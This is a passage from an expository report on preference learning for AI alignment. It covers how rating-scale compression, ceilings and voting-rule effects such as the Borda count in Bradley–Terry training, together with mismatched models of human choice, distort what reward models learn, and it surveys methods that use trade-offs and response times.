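A value well below 1 means that a person rates prompts on the same theme more alike than prompts picked at random.

Severe annotators may look consistent only because ratings near 100 have little room to vary. Dividing by the variance of random sets partly corrects for this. If one person's ratings are a copy of someone else's compressed into the range from 90 to 100, both variances shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays the same.

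The ratio changes if the scale cuts off only a person's highest ratings. Suppose a strict annotator always gives 40 points more than a lenient one but cannot go above 100. Both rate three prompts on each of three themes, two of them serious and one mild.

| | Lenient annotator | Strict annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in each serious theme | 60, 80, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Ratings in the mild theme | 0, 20, 40 | 40, 60, 80 |
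| Inconsistency in each serious theme | 0.33 | 0 |
| Inconsistency in the mild theme | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Average inconsistency | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Both annotators follow a fixed rule, but the strict one looks more consistent. With one serious theme instead of two, the averages would be 0.29 and 0.31, and the strict annotator would look slightly less consistent. So a ceiling on the scale can make severity and consistency appear linked if enough themes are near the top. The appendices include no test of whether this happened.

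The way Li and colleagues built the dataset suggests another explanation. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, and then selected 150 prompts with a range of harm levels and topics. Prompts on the same theme can differ a lot in harm, so an annotator who judges each request on its merits will rate them very differently. If harm levels were spread evenly across the themes, that annotator's inconsistency would be about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. An annotator who gives 100 to anything that mentions children would look very consistent on that theme and also have a high average.

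The measure may therefore partly capture how much people judge by topic. If so, the correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating would mean that people who judge by topic give harsher ratings, and it would be weak evidence of how settled anyone's opinions are. Asking the same people to rate some of the prompts twice would show which explanation is right.

### Carelessness and ordinary noise

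Annotators who are not paying attention also contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues say the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but they do not show the analysis. Their results for the three equivalent pairs are better evidence. Only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24% for the reactor prompts and 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software.

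Someone who clicks at random will give two ratings more than 30 points apart about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). The rate on the harmless questions was 5%, so at most about one respondent in ten was clicking at random, which would account for only about 5 of the 24 percentage points on the reactor prompts. Milder carelessness could still explain part of the rest. Someone skimming can tell that a question about a chief executive's degree is harmless, but may miss what someone is asking for in a technical request.

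Developers could also use their statistical models to account for inconsistent answers, for example by estimating a separate error rate for each annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer models could probably fit any pattern of errors, but object that a single noise model treats different problems alike. The same error rate could come from three kinds of inconsistency. If a person picks response A over B in 75% of contexts, the model can reasonably learn a weak preference for A. If a person has no opinion, there is nothing to learn. If the choice depends on which response comes first, the model learns an order effect that it should ignore.

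Their other reply, unlike this argument, depends on the disputed figures. They say that standard noise models are worst at handling errors that lean in one direction, and their evidence for such a lean is the link between inconsistency and lenient ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues found no sign of a small group of unsuitable annotators whom developers could avoid hiring to reduce inconsistency. The annotators' inconsistency varied smoothly from low to high, and age, education, politics, personality and experience of online abuse predicted almost none of it. The analysis included only 97 annotators, so it could have missed small effects, but traits useful for screening should have shown up.

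## What a learner gets wrong when it takes the answers at face value

A person who never contradicts themselves can still mislead a learner that takes their ratings at face value. Suppose someone values three outcomes at 1, 10 and 1,000, and always rates outcomes by the rule

r = 2 + 2 log₁₀ v

A person rates three outcomes 2, 4 and 8, and will give the same ratings next month. The ratings put the outcomes in the right order, so a learner that has to pick one outcome for this person will pick the best one. The learner goes wrong when its decision depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

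For example, a learner may have to choose between giving one person the best outcome and giving three people with the same values the middle one. It adds up the ratings, gets 8 for the one person and 12 for the three, and helps the three, even though the true totals are 1,000 and 30.

It may also have to choose between the middle outcome for certain and a 25% chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise. The ratings favour the certain outcome:

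Certain outcome: 4

Gamble: 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5

The certain outcome is really worth 10 and the gamble about 251, so the learner turns down an option 25 times as good. It would accept the gamble only if the chance of the best outcome were above one in three, but it should accept at any chance above 0.9%.

A wrong zero contributes to the first mistake but not to the second. If the learner subtracted 2 from every rating, three middle outcomes would total 6, the same as one best outcome. The subtraction would also lower the certain outcome and the gamble by 2 each, so the learner's choice between them would not change.

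### Correcting ratings that were right

A learner that suspects compression could reverse the rule:

v = 10^((r − 2)/2)

This recovers the true values for the person above. But suppose someone else's ratings are linear, and the outcomes are worth 2, 4 and 8 to them. The learner would give up the middle outcome for a gamble with a 1% chance of the best outcome and a 99% chance of the worst. It would value the gamble at 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99 and the middle outcome at 10. To this person, the gamble is worth only 2.06, and the middle outcome is worth 4.

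Extreme ratings also dominate the result. One person who marks a 10 counts for 10,000, as much as a thousand people who mark a 4. Even small errors no longer cancel out. If someone's settled rating is 6, the formula gives 100, but if they mark 5 half the time and 7 the other half, the converted values average 174.

A more careful learner could assign each reading a probability and average over them, but its choice would depend on how it scales the two readings. In the original units, taking the 25% gamble gains 241 if the logarithmic reading is right and loses 0.5 if the linear one is. The learner should then gamble even if it gives the logarithmic reading a probability of only 1%. If it rescales both readings so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, the gain is 0.24 and the loss 0.08, and it should gamble only if that probability is above 26%. The ratings provide no reason to prefer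 one scaling to the other.

### Combining people whose answers cover different ranges

The same difficulty arises when a learner combines several people's answers. For example, Nina, Omar and Beth might each rate three projects by saying how many times as valuable each project is as the one they value least.

| | Garden | Bridge | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Omar | 5 | 2 | 1 |
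| Beth | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The clinic has the highest average by far, although Omar and Beth both put it last. Nina's answers cover three orders of magnitude, so the other two could reverse their answers without changing the winner. The ranges that Sempere's researchers gave for their documents differed even more. Averaging the logarithms of the answers would remove differences in the units people privately use, but not differences in their ranges, and the clinic would still win.

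Researchers can limit Nina's influence by putting everyone's answers on a common scale before averaging them. They could replace each answer with the project's share of that person's total, its position between their lowest and highest answers, or its rank among their answers.

| Method | Garden | Bridge | Clinic | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the answers | 3 | 5.3 | 334 | Clinic |
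| Average share of the person's total | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.41 | Clinic |
| Average position in the range | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.33 | Garden |
| Average position in the ranking | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Bridge |

Each method treats people as equal in a different way. Averaging the answers assumes that a unit is worth the same on everyone's scale, so that the garden matters as much to Nina as the clinic does to Omar. If that is true, the clinic is the best choice.

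Using shares assumes that everyone has the same total amount of value to divide among the projects. This still favours people who care about one thing above all. Nina's best and worst projects are 0.99 apart and Beth's only 0.38, so Nina has more than twice as much influence on the result. Shares also require a rating scale with a true zero, because adding 100 to all of Beth's answers would make her shares nearly equal.

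Using the range assumes that everyone cares equally about getting their best project instead of their worst. It also makes the result depend on which projects are on the list. Suppose the researchers add a playground, which Omar values at 21 and the other two people value at 1. Omar's range is now wider, so his rescaled value for the garden falls from 1 to 0.2. The bridge now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the original three projects.

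Ranking treats every step in a person's order as equally important, so a difference between 10 and 1,000 counts the same as one between 3 and 4. It also gives people a reason to misreport their order. If Omar ranked the bridge last instead of second, he would turn its win into a three-way tie that includes his favourite, the garden.

Adding 100 to all of one person's scores leaves that person's choices unchanged, but it may change who seems worst off. If a learner works only from choices, a rule that helps the worst-off person could therefore give different answers from the same data. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's scores avoids this problem, and they argue that unequal weights would need a strong justification.

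Giving everyone's scores equal weight may still give some people more influence, because one unit of score can represent a different strength of feeling for each person. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the gap between two options' scores from how consistently a person chooses one over the other. Someone who chooses consistently therefore gets larger gaps, and more influence, than someone who feels just as strongly but wavers.

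### How choices turn into a Borda count

Most reward models learn from pairwise choices, so developers may not realise that they have picked a method of combining people's answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that training a Bradley–Terry model on choices from people who disagree amounts to using the Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to another option on the list. It produces the same order as averaging people's rankings, so a reward model trained on Nina, Omar and Beth's choices would put the bridge first and the clinic last.

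The reason lies in how training sets the scores. Training raises an option's score if people choose it more often than the model predicts, and lowers it if they choose it less often. Training stops when the two rates match for every option:

average over z of P(y chosen over z) = average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_y − u_z)))

The left side is the Borda count of option y. The right side rises with u_y, the score of y, so options with higher Borda counts get higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every option.

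Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 100. Including the information is worth 19.2 units per user on average, but 80% of users choose against it, so the reward model scores it lower than leaving the information out. The score would be the same if each low-income student gained a million units.

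Income is an example of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data the model receives. If hidden context affects every option's value in the same random way, the learned order matches the order of average values. Otherwise, the learned order can be wrong even if, in every pair, a majority prefers the option with the higher average value. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the right order from anonymous choices alone, however many there are. A model trained on numerical values would converge on the average, but people would have to report those values accurately.

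Giving less weight to extreme values can be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also tested what happens when annotators follow different instructions. In one dataset, some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two responses and others the more harmless one. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of prompts, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds of choice. But the harmlessness model identified the more helpful answer only 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 68.2% for the combined model.

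Work since those 2023 results has extended the theorem and found further weaknesses. Shirali and colleagues showed that direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count. The result can therefore depend on how often annotators see each response. In one of their examples, two responses compete for first place and a third makes up 2% of the responses annotators see. Raising its share to 4% changes which of the other two wins, even with unlimited data.

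The researchers found a similar effect in a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next vehicle. The top answer by Borda count was only the second or third choice of each political group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average value. The survey did not measure how strongly people felt, so the researchers inferred it from how many people in each group gave each answer. The example therefore shows that the two rules disagree, but not which one better reflects people's values.

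Borda is one of many voting rules. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes 23 voters ranking three options, where three well-known rules each produce a different winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can reject an option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. Developers sometimes switch rules unintentionally. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many take a majority vote among annotators before training, and the model then ranks responses by how many of these head-to-head votes they win.

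Halpern and colleagues also bound how much value a learner can lose in this way. They assume that every person's values lie between 0 and 1, and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with each difference in value multiplied by a constant, η. A larger η means people choose more reliably. The measure of loss is the highest average value the learner could have achieved divided by the average value it did achieve. For a learner that picks the Borda winner, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to η. When η is large, no method that uses one choice per annotator can guarantee a ratio below about η/2.

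More reliable choices make the guarantee worse because, when people only make choices, hesitation is the only sign of how strongly they feel.

### More answers and stronger optimisation

Collecting more answers doesn't help when the errors all go in the same direction. Suppose the person who rates the three outcomes 2, 4 and 8 also makes random slips with a standard deviation of 1 point. A learner with one rating of each outcome will wrongly refuse the 25% gamble about 65% of the time. The rest of the time, the slips happen to lead it to the right choice. With ten ratings of each outcome, it is wrong 89% of the time, and with a hundred, more than 99.9%, because more ratings reduce the effect of the slips but not of the compression.

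*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in simulations and in data on choices between payments at different times. With more data, the error of a method that used only people's choices levelled off above zero. A method that also used how long people took to choose did not have this problem, but it assumes that everyone needs equally strong evidence before deciding, which is another way of giving people a common unit.

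A more powerful system also does more damage with the same wrong trade-off. Suppose 1,000 people are about to receive the best outcome, and a system can replace any one person's best outcome with the middle outcome for three people. Each replacement raises the total of the ratings by 4 and lowers the true total by 970. A weak system that makes 10 replacements destroys about 1% of the true value, while a strong one that makes all 1,000 destroys 97% and raises the total of the ratings from 8,000 to 12,000.

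Language models show how optimisation can turn a tiny error into a large one. Halpern and colleagues give the standard formula for the result of training against a reward model:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

A larger β means stronger optimisation. We can apply the formula to an example from Shirali and colleagues, which has three equally common types of users who value summaries of different lengths.

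| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value, but they win 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so the reward model scores them 0.013 higher. If the language model originally wrote each length a third of the time, this same gap will lead it to write medium summaries 34% of the time when β is 1, 64% when β is 100, and 99.7% when β is 500.

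### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

A learner could correct for errors in the ratings by learning the reporting function together with the values, but Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this requires further assumptions. Many combinations of a reward (what a person wants) and a planner (how they act on it) produce the same behaviour. The table applies their construction to ratings of 2, 4 and 8.

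| Values of the three outcomes | How the person answers |
|---|---|
| 1, 10 and 1,000 | Compresses the values logarithmically |
| 2, 4 and 8 | Reports the values exactly |
| 0, 0 and 0 | Writes 2, 4 and 8 regardless of value |
| −1, −10 and −1,000 | Gives higher ratings to worse outcomes |

All four rows predict the ratings perfectly. More questions would not rule out any of these types of explanation, because each can be extended to fit any further answers. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point by assuming that the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, any reward function is compatible with that behaviour. Whatever the learner does, its loss under some compatible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

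Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation that reproduces the person's behaviour must contain about as much information as the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations need almost nothing more, so they are among the simplest: that the person has no values and acts by fixed habit, that they are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do, and that they are perfectly irrational and want the opposite.

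The correct explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify each human bias. For example, an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full explanation would have to include the size of both effects. Reversing the correct explanation, so that the person has the opposite values and always acts against them, adds only two minus signs. A learner therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

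The proof covers the absurd and reversed explanations, assuming the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that the correct explanation is longer is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments such as the long, unsuccessful search for a simple theory of human rationality.

To choose among the rows of the table, a learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, or assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake. "People give higher ratings to things they like more" rules out the last row. "People are not indifferent to everything" rules out the third. Choosing between the first two rows requires an assumption about the scale, for instance that a person compresses values in the same way they compress something we can measure. People constantly use such assumptions to judge each other's mistakes, and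 they often agree. But what they judge to be rational varies between cultures, and even between occasions for the same person.

Knowing how a person reaches a decision would also help. In an example from the paper, Alice holds a strong poker hand and bets against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. Her bet is the same in both cases, but her reasoning differs. An observer who could see each step of that reasoning, and knew what it referred to, could tell which motive she had.

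### How wrong the model of the person can be

Any model of how people answer will be imperfect, so it matters how much damage a small error in the model does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports one discouraging result and one encouraging result.

They proved that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions the learner happens to observe, which real people are unlikely to do. If behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, the error has a limit:

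expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average difference between modelled and actual behaviour

Here c measures how sharply the data distinguish one reward from another. The formula uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Roughly, the condition holds if raising the reward for an option never makes people less likely to choose it. At least one simple navigation problem violates this condition.

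Their experiments support the encouraging result. Some simulated agents underestimated how often chance would push them off course, and others cared too much about immediate rewards. The researchers also collected data from 10 people playing a spacecraft-landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers made the learner's model of the players more accurate, its estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved. But in each test the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, which is much simpler than a person's values.

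A small error in the inferred reward can also lead to a large error in decisions, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the learner correctly models the person who gave ratings of 2, 4 and 8 as compressing values logarithmically, but its estimate of how much is slightly off. The person's ratings actually rise by 2 points for every tenfold increase in value.

| Points per tenfold increase assumed by the learner | Inferred value of the best outcome |
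|---|---|
| 2.2 | 534 |
| 2.0 (correct) | 1,000 |
| 1.9 | 1,438 |
| 1.5 | 10,000 |

An error of 5% in the rule changes the inferred value by 44%, and an error of 25% multiplies it by ten. A nearly correct model is still far better than taking the answers at face value, which would make the best outcome only four times as good as the worst.

A learner's wrong assumptions about how a person makes choices may do more harm than the person's irrationality. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared learners that knew how a simulated person was irrational with learners that assumed the person was approximately rational. Assuming approximate rationality made the inferences much worse, while the type of irrationality mattered far less when the learner knew about it. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a distant one. A learner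 that assumes they considered both will conclude that the distant reward can't be much better.

### Where a face-value reading is harmless

A learner can safely take ratings at face value when it has to pick one option for one person, because any rule that gives better options higher ratings leads to the same choice. It can also safely compare two gambles if, for every outcome, one gives at least as high a chance as the other of getting that outcome or a better one. That gamble's average is then at least as high as the other's, both in true value and in ratings under any such rule.

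The order is less reliable once a learner combines different people's answers. Bond and Lang showed for happiness ratings that the averages can be in the wrong order even when each person's order is correct. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can score response A above response B even when every annotator preferred B. This can happen because real reward models calculate all their scores from shared parameters, and the parameter values that best fit the other comparisons may get the unanimous one wrong.

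Taking the answers at face value also does little harm when the options are close in value, since a short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight. Suppose a person uses the same logarithmic rule as before, and a learner has to choose between a gamble on the best and worst options and a sure option exactly halfway between them in value. The learner should take the gamble if the chance of the best outcome is above 50%.

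| Value of the best option compared with the worst | Chance the learner requires |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 52% |
| 2 times | 58% |
| 10 times | 74% |
| 1,000 times | 90% |

Errors of a few percentage points rarely matter when the options are nearly equal. But a narrow range of values does not correct a wrong zero point. If two outcomes are worth 1 and 1.2, the person rates them 2 and 2.16. Giving the worse outcome to 11 people then seems better than giving the better outcome to 10, because the ratings total 22 and 21.6, although the true totals are 11 and 12.

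## Ways to correct the answers or ask better questions

If people use rating scales badly, researchers can instead ask only which of two things is better. Suppose someone who values a thing at v gives it the rating r = a + bv, where b is positive. Whatever a and b are, they rate A above B exactly when they value A more. The same is true of any rule that gives higher numbers to things they value more. Pairwise choices therefore avoid the problems that arise when people use their own units or shift, stretch or compress the scale.

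Asking people to choose between two responses leaves less room for exaggeration than asking them to rate each one, because a choice has no extreme answer to give. Conitzer and colleagues describe an evaluator who thinks a response deserves a 3 but expects two others to give it a 6. An honest 3 would make the average 5. By reporting 0, the evaluator can lower the average to 4, which is closer to the score they think is right. Using the median instead of the average would prevent this, because the median is 6 either way.

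The drawback is that every choice counts the same, however strong the preference. If Ruth valued a park 60 units above a library and Tom valued the library 20 units above the park, their choices would cancel out, although the park is worth more to them on average.

### How far choices can measure a gap

Developers try to estimate the gap between two responses' scores from how often people agree on which is better. Suppose 100 people choose between the same two responses and the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

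| Gap between the scores | Chance that a person picks the better response | Chance that all 100 do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | Almost 0 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 16% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 78% |
| 9 | 99.99% | 99% |
| 12 | 99.999% | 99.9% |

With 100 labels, we could often tell a gap of 4 from a gap of 9, but not 9 from 12. At a gap of 4, one or two people usually pick the worse response. At 9, people pick it only about once in 8,000 choices, and at 12 about once in 160,000. Comparing each response with others of intermediate quality helps, because a gap of 12 can be split into four steps of 3. People pick the worse response about 5% of the time at each step, which is often enough to measure.

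The total still has no fixed unit, because the model measures gaps relative to the noise in people's choices. Instructions that made annotators more careful would widen every measured gap without changing what anyone values.

### Asking about amounts and chances

Person trade-off questions measure how much more someone values one outcome than another by varying the number of people helped. Someone who values three outcomes at 1, 10 and 1,000 should switch from giving one person the best outcome to giving a group the middle one when the group reaches 100 people. A person whose answers are noisier will waver over a wider range of group sizes, but the middle of that range should still be about 100, so the unit of value no longer depends on the amount of noise.

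Chances can be used in a similar way. This person should trade the middle outcome for a gamble between the best and the worst once the chance of the best reaches 0.9%. That puts the middle outcome's value 0.9% of the way from the worst to the best.

Both kinds of question introduce their own errors. In experiments with gambles, people tend to give small chances too much weight. If this person treats a small chance as five times as large as it is, they will switch at 0.18%, and we will put the middle outcome at 2.8 instead of 10. The question about numbers of people can produce a ratio that is too low or too high. Someone who starts from one person and adjusts too little may stop at 20, while someone who hardly notices the difference between 100 people and 1,000 may not stop until the number is in the thousands.

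### A million choices about wellbeing

*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) used amounts in this way on a large scale. The same 3,358 people who had answered the calibration questions about circles and imagined lives made over a million choices about 126 aspects of wellbeing, such as their children's health, their financial security and their income compared with other people's.

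Participants first rated their current level of an aspect from 0 to 100. They then chose between small changes, such as a rise from 58 to 62 in one aspect or a rise of a different size in another. The survey picked each change at random from 1 to 8 points, and about half the time it asked about falls instead of rises. If M is the value of one more point of an aspect, a person should choose the change in A when

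M_A × (change in A) > M_B × (change in B)

Taking logarithms and allowing for mistakes gives

log M_A − log M_B + log(change in A / change in B) + error > 0

Someone who finds it hard to choose between 2 more points of A and 6 more points of B values a point of A about three times as much as a point of B. The known sizes of the changes provide a unit of measurement, which ordinary pairwise choices lack. The researchers estimated a separate error rate for each person, which gives more weight to people who choose consistently.

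The main estimates come from 574,282 choices by the 896 people who completed enough of the survey to cover every aspect, about 640 each. Parents valued a point of their children's health 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect. Most other aspects of family, money and health were worth 5 to 20 times the average, life satisfaction was worth about twice the average, and status ranked near the bottom.

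The ranking in these results is more reliable than the ratios. People never had to choose between 1 point of one aspect and more than 8 points of another, so no single choice could show directly that one aspect was worth 67 times as much as another. The model has to estimate such ratios from chains of comparisons and from how rarely people choose against the more valuable aspect.

It also assumes that people respond fully to the size of a change, so that 8 points attract them twice as much as 4. Suppose they respond with an elasticity k below 1, as people did in most studies of quantity. The choices then fit the model best at

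estimated ratio = (true ratio)^(1/k)

With a k of 0.5, someone who values one aspect 8 times as much as another would seem to value it 64 times as much. Insensitivity to quantity makes stated payments vary too little, but here it would exaggerate the differences between aspects.

To check their estimates, Benjamin and colleagues invited people from the same group to rate each aspect on a nine-point scale in answer to three different questions. The last column below, calculated from the published slopes, shows how many times as valuable an aspect is when its rating is one standard deviation higher.

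| Question about each aspect | Correlation with the logarithm of its estimated value | Ratio of values |
|---|---|---|
| How important is it to you? | 0.84 | 4.4 |
| How eager would you be to get a little more? | 0.87 | 11 |
| How much would you give up to get more? | 0.93 | 7.5 |

The match was closest when the question mentioned giving something up, as the choices did. But both sides of this comparison are survey answers, so any error they share, such as one caused by the wish to look good, would raise the correlation. Benjamin and colleagues found that people's views on which desires look bad could explain 15% of the variation in the logarithms of the values, although some of that link may reflect what people really want. They acknowledge that real decisions would be a better test, but cite an earlier experiment with beef steaks. In that experiment, hypothetical choices may have overstated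 the total people would pay, but they gave about the same value for small improvements as choices with real money.

Ratings rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the estimated values, a pattern Benjamin and colleagues compare to the way people perceive loudness and brightness. If they are right, people compress importance ratings far more than the tests on height, weight and life satisfaction suggested, and a learner that used such ratings without correcting them would greatly understate the differences between aspects.

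The straight line may instead appear because people answer both kinds of question from the same feeling of importance, choosing the aspect that feels more important unless the change on offer is much smaller. The model would then turn differences in that feeling into differences in the logarithm of value, and the line would be straight whatever the true values were. Asking people to choose between 1 point on one aspect and 50 points on another would help separate the two explanations, because they predict very different answers for aspects with middling ratios.

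### When ratings do better

Questions about trade-offs and payments take more effort to answer than ratings and do not always give better data. *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice* (Hascher, Desai and Krajbich, 2021) tested three ways of asking people how much they like snacks. One group rated each snack from 0 to 4 with nothing at stake. A second used the same scale, but knew they might receive the higher-rated of two random snacks. A third said what they would pay, from $0 to $4, under a random-price rule that made it best to answer honestly. Everyone then chose between pairs of the snacks, knowing they might get one they had chosen.

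The table shows how often people chose the snack they had valued more highly.

| | Rating, nothing at stake | Rating, with a snack at stake | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (181 people, in a laboratory) | 78.4% | 76.1% | 71.8% |
| Second experiment (206 people, online) | 73.6% | 73.2% | 71.3% |

Ratings did clearly better than payments in the first experiment and slightly better in the second, where the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant. Real stakes did not improve the ratings. Carelessness does not seem to explain the weaker result for payments, because people took longer to name a price than to give a rating.

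Hascher and colleagues think the main problem was that people used only a small part of the scale for their payments. In the first experiment, one person's payments varied about a third as much as another person's ratings. When the payments for two snacks are a few cents apart, a small error is enough to reverse their order. Leaving out pairs less than half a point or half a dollar apart reduced the gap in the first experiment from 6.6 to 2.5 percentage points.

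This is good evidence for using ratings to predict which snack a person will choose, but it doesn't show how many times as much they like it as another snack, because a prediction counted as correct whenever the order was right. The researchers describe ratings as ordinal and payments as a measure of economic value. If someone likes most snacks about equally, similar payments are accurate, and ratings spread over the whole scale exaggerate the differences.

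Theory also supports keeping ratings when people use a scale in wildly different ways. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Jingyan Wang and Nihar Shah (2018) proved that keeping only the order of each person's answers can throw away useful information, even when we know nothing about how each person uses the scale.

In the simplest case, two raters each judge one of two projects, assigned at random. Since each rater sees only one project, we have no rankings to use, so we can only guess which project is better and be right half the time. Picking the project with the higher rating can be just as unreliable. Suppose one rater would give the better project 0.9 and the worse one 0.8, while the other would give them 0.3 and 0.1. The first rater's project always gets the higher rating, so we are right only when that rater happens to get the better project, which is half the time.

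Wang and Shah's solution is to pick the higher-rated project more often when the ratings are further apart. With ratings between 0 and 1, we pick it with probability

(1 + difference between the ratings) / 2

If the lenient rater judges the better project, the ratings are 0.9 and 0.1, and we pick correctly 90% of the time. If the harsh rater judges it, the ratings are 0.3 and 0.8, and we pick correctly only 25% of the time. The average is 57.5%. In general, if f and g are the two raters' reporting functions and A is the better project, the chance of picking correctly is

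1/2 + [f(A) − f(B) + g(A) − g(B)] / 4

Each rater gives A a higher rating than they would give B, so the chance of picking the better project is always above one half, however strangely they use the scale. Random errors in the ratings do not change this result if they average out to zero. But the gain over guessing can be tiny. If each rater would put the two projects only 0.01 apart, the chance is 50.5%. The method also identifies only which project is more likely to be better, and it requires us to pick the lower-rated one some of the time. If both raters had judged both projects without error, their rankings would have shown which was better.

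### Timing the choice

Echenique and colleagues try to recover the strength of a preference from pairwise choices by recording how long people take. They use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, which treats a choice as a running tally of evidence. The tally starts at zero and moves up and down at random, but it drifts towards the better option at a rate v, the difference in value between the options. The person chooses A when the tally reaches b, or B when it reaches −b. A cautious person has a larger b. The model implies that

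P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

average time = b × tanh(bv) / v

The first line is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score gap of 2bv. It contains only the product of b and v, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether a person has a strong preference or is being cautious. Response times let us tell the two apart, as this example shows.

| | Difference in value (v) | Caution (b) | Chance of choosing A | Average time |
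|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference, hasty person | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Weak preference, cautious person | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same b to make this work with anonymous annotators, who may each make only one choice. They derive a weight for each choice that depends on how long it took. If b is 1, a choice for A counts as 3 if it took 0.25 units of time, 1 if it took 0.5, 0.16 if it took 1, and almost nothing if it took 2. A choice for B has the same weight, but negative. With enough people, the average of these weights approaches the average difference in value, which a Borda count can get wrong.

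The method also needs an estimate of b, which comes mainly from the fastest choices. Even someone with a strong preference needs time to reach the boundary, so very fast choices are rare when b is large. The estimate improves slowly with more data.

In the researchers' simulations, the method worked whether people's preferences varied evenly or had long tails. The researchers also used real data, 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a payment of 10 after a delay of up to a year, to estimate the average weights people gave to money and delay. With 5,000 choices, the similarity between the estimated and actual weights was 0.998 when the method used times and about 0.994 without them, where 1 is a perfect match.

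Both scores are high, so response times had little room to improve them. The real test also compared only the balance between the two weights, not their size. The "actual" weights came from a Bradley–Terry model of each person's choices, because nobody knows the true weights.

Large differences in value would be harder to measure. In the Pell Grant example, where most users lost 1 unit and a minority gained 100, the minority should decide about 76 times as fast if b is 1. If the majority took 10 seconds, the minority would have to decide in an eighth of a second, which is too little time to read the options. Echenique and colleagues suggest a way to allow for reading time, but for AI responses that time will be long and vary with the length of the text. Annotators who click without reading are another problem, since the method treats a fast choice as a sign of strong feeling.

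Developers could find out with little effort whether these problems matter. According to Echenique and colleagues, standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include response times, although a website can easily record them.

### Changing the question to fit the learner

Researchers can help people give answers that fit the learner's model of how people answer, instead of adapting that model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a computer game in which a vehicle drives across a grid. Players lose 1 point per move, gain 1 for a coin, and gain 50 for reaching the goal. Participants learned these rules, then compared pairs of short paths.

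A person could judge a path by the points the vehicle collects on it, or by how good the driving decisions are. If the vehicle picks up a coin while heading away from the goal, the path may look good by the first standard and bad by the second. A learner that assumes the wrong standard will incorrectly estimate how much people value coins and goals, even if they answer carefully. The researchers who compared documents in Sempere's app had a similar problem when they were unsure what "value" meant.

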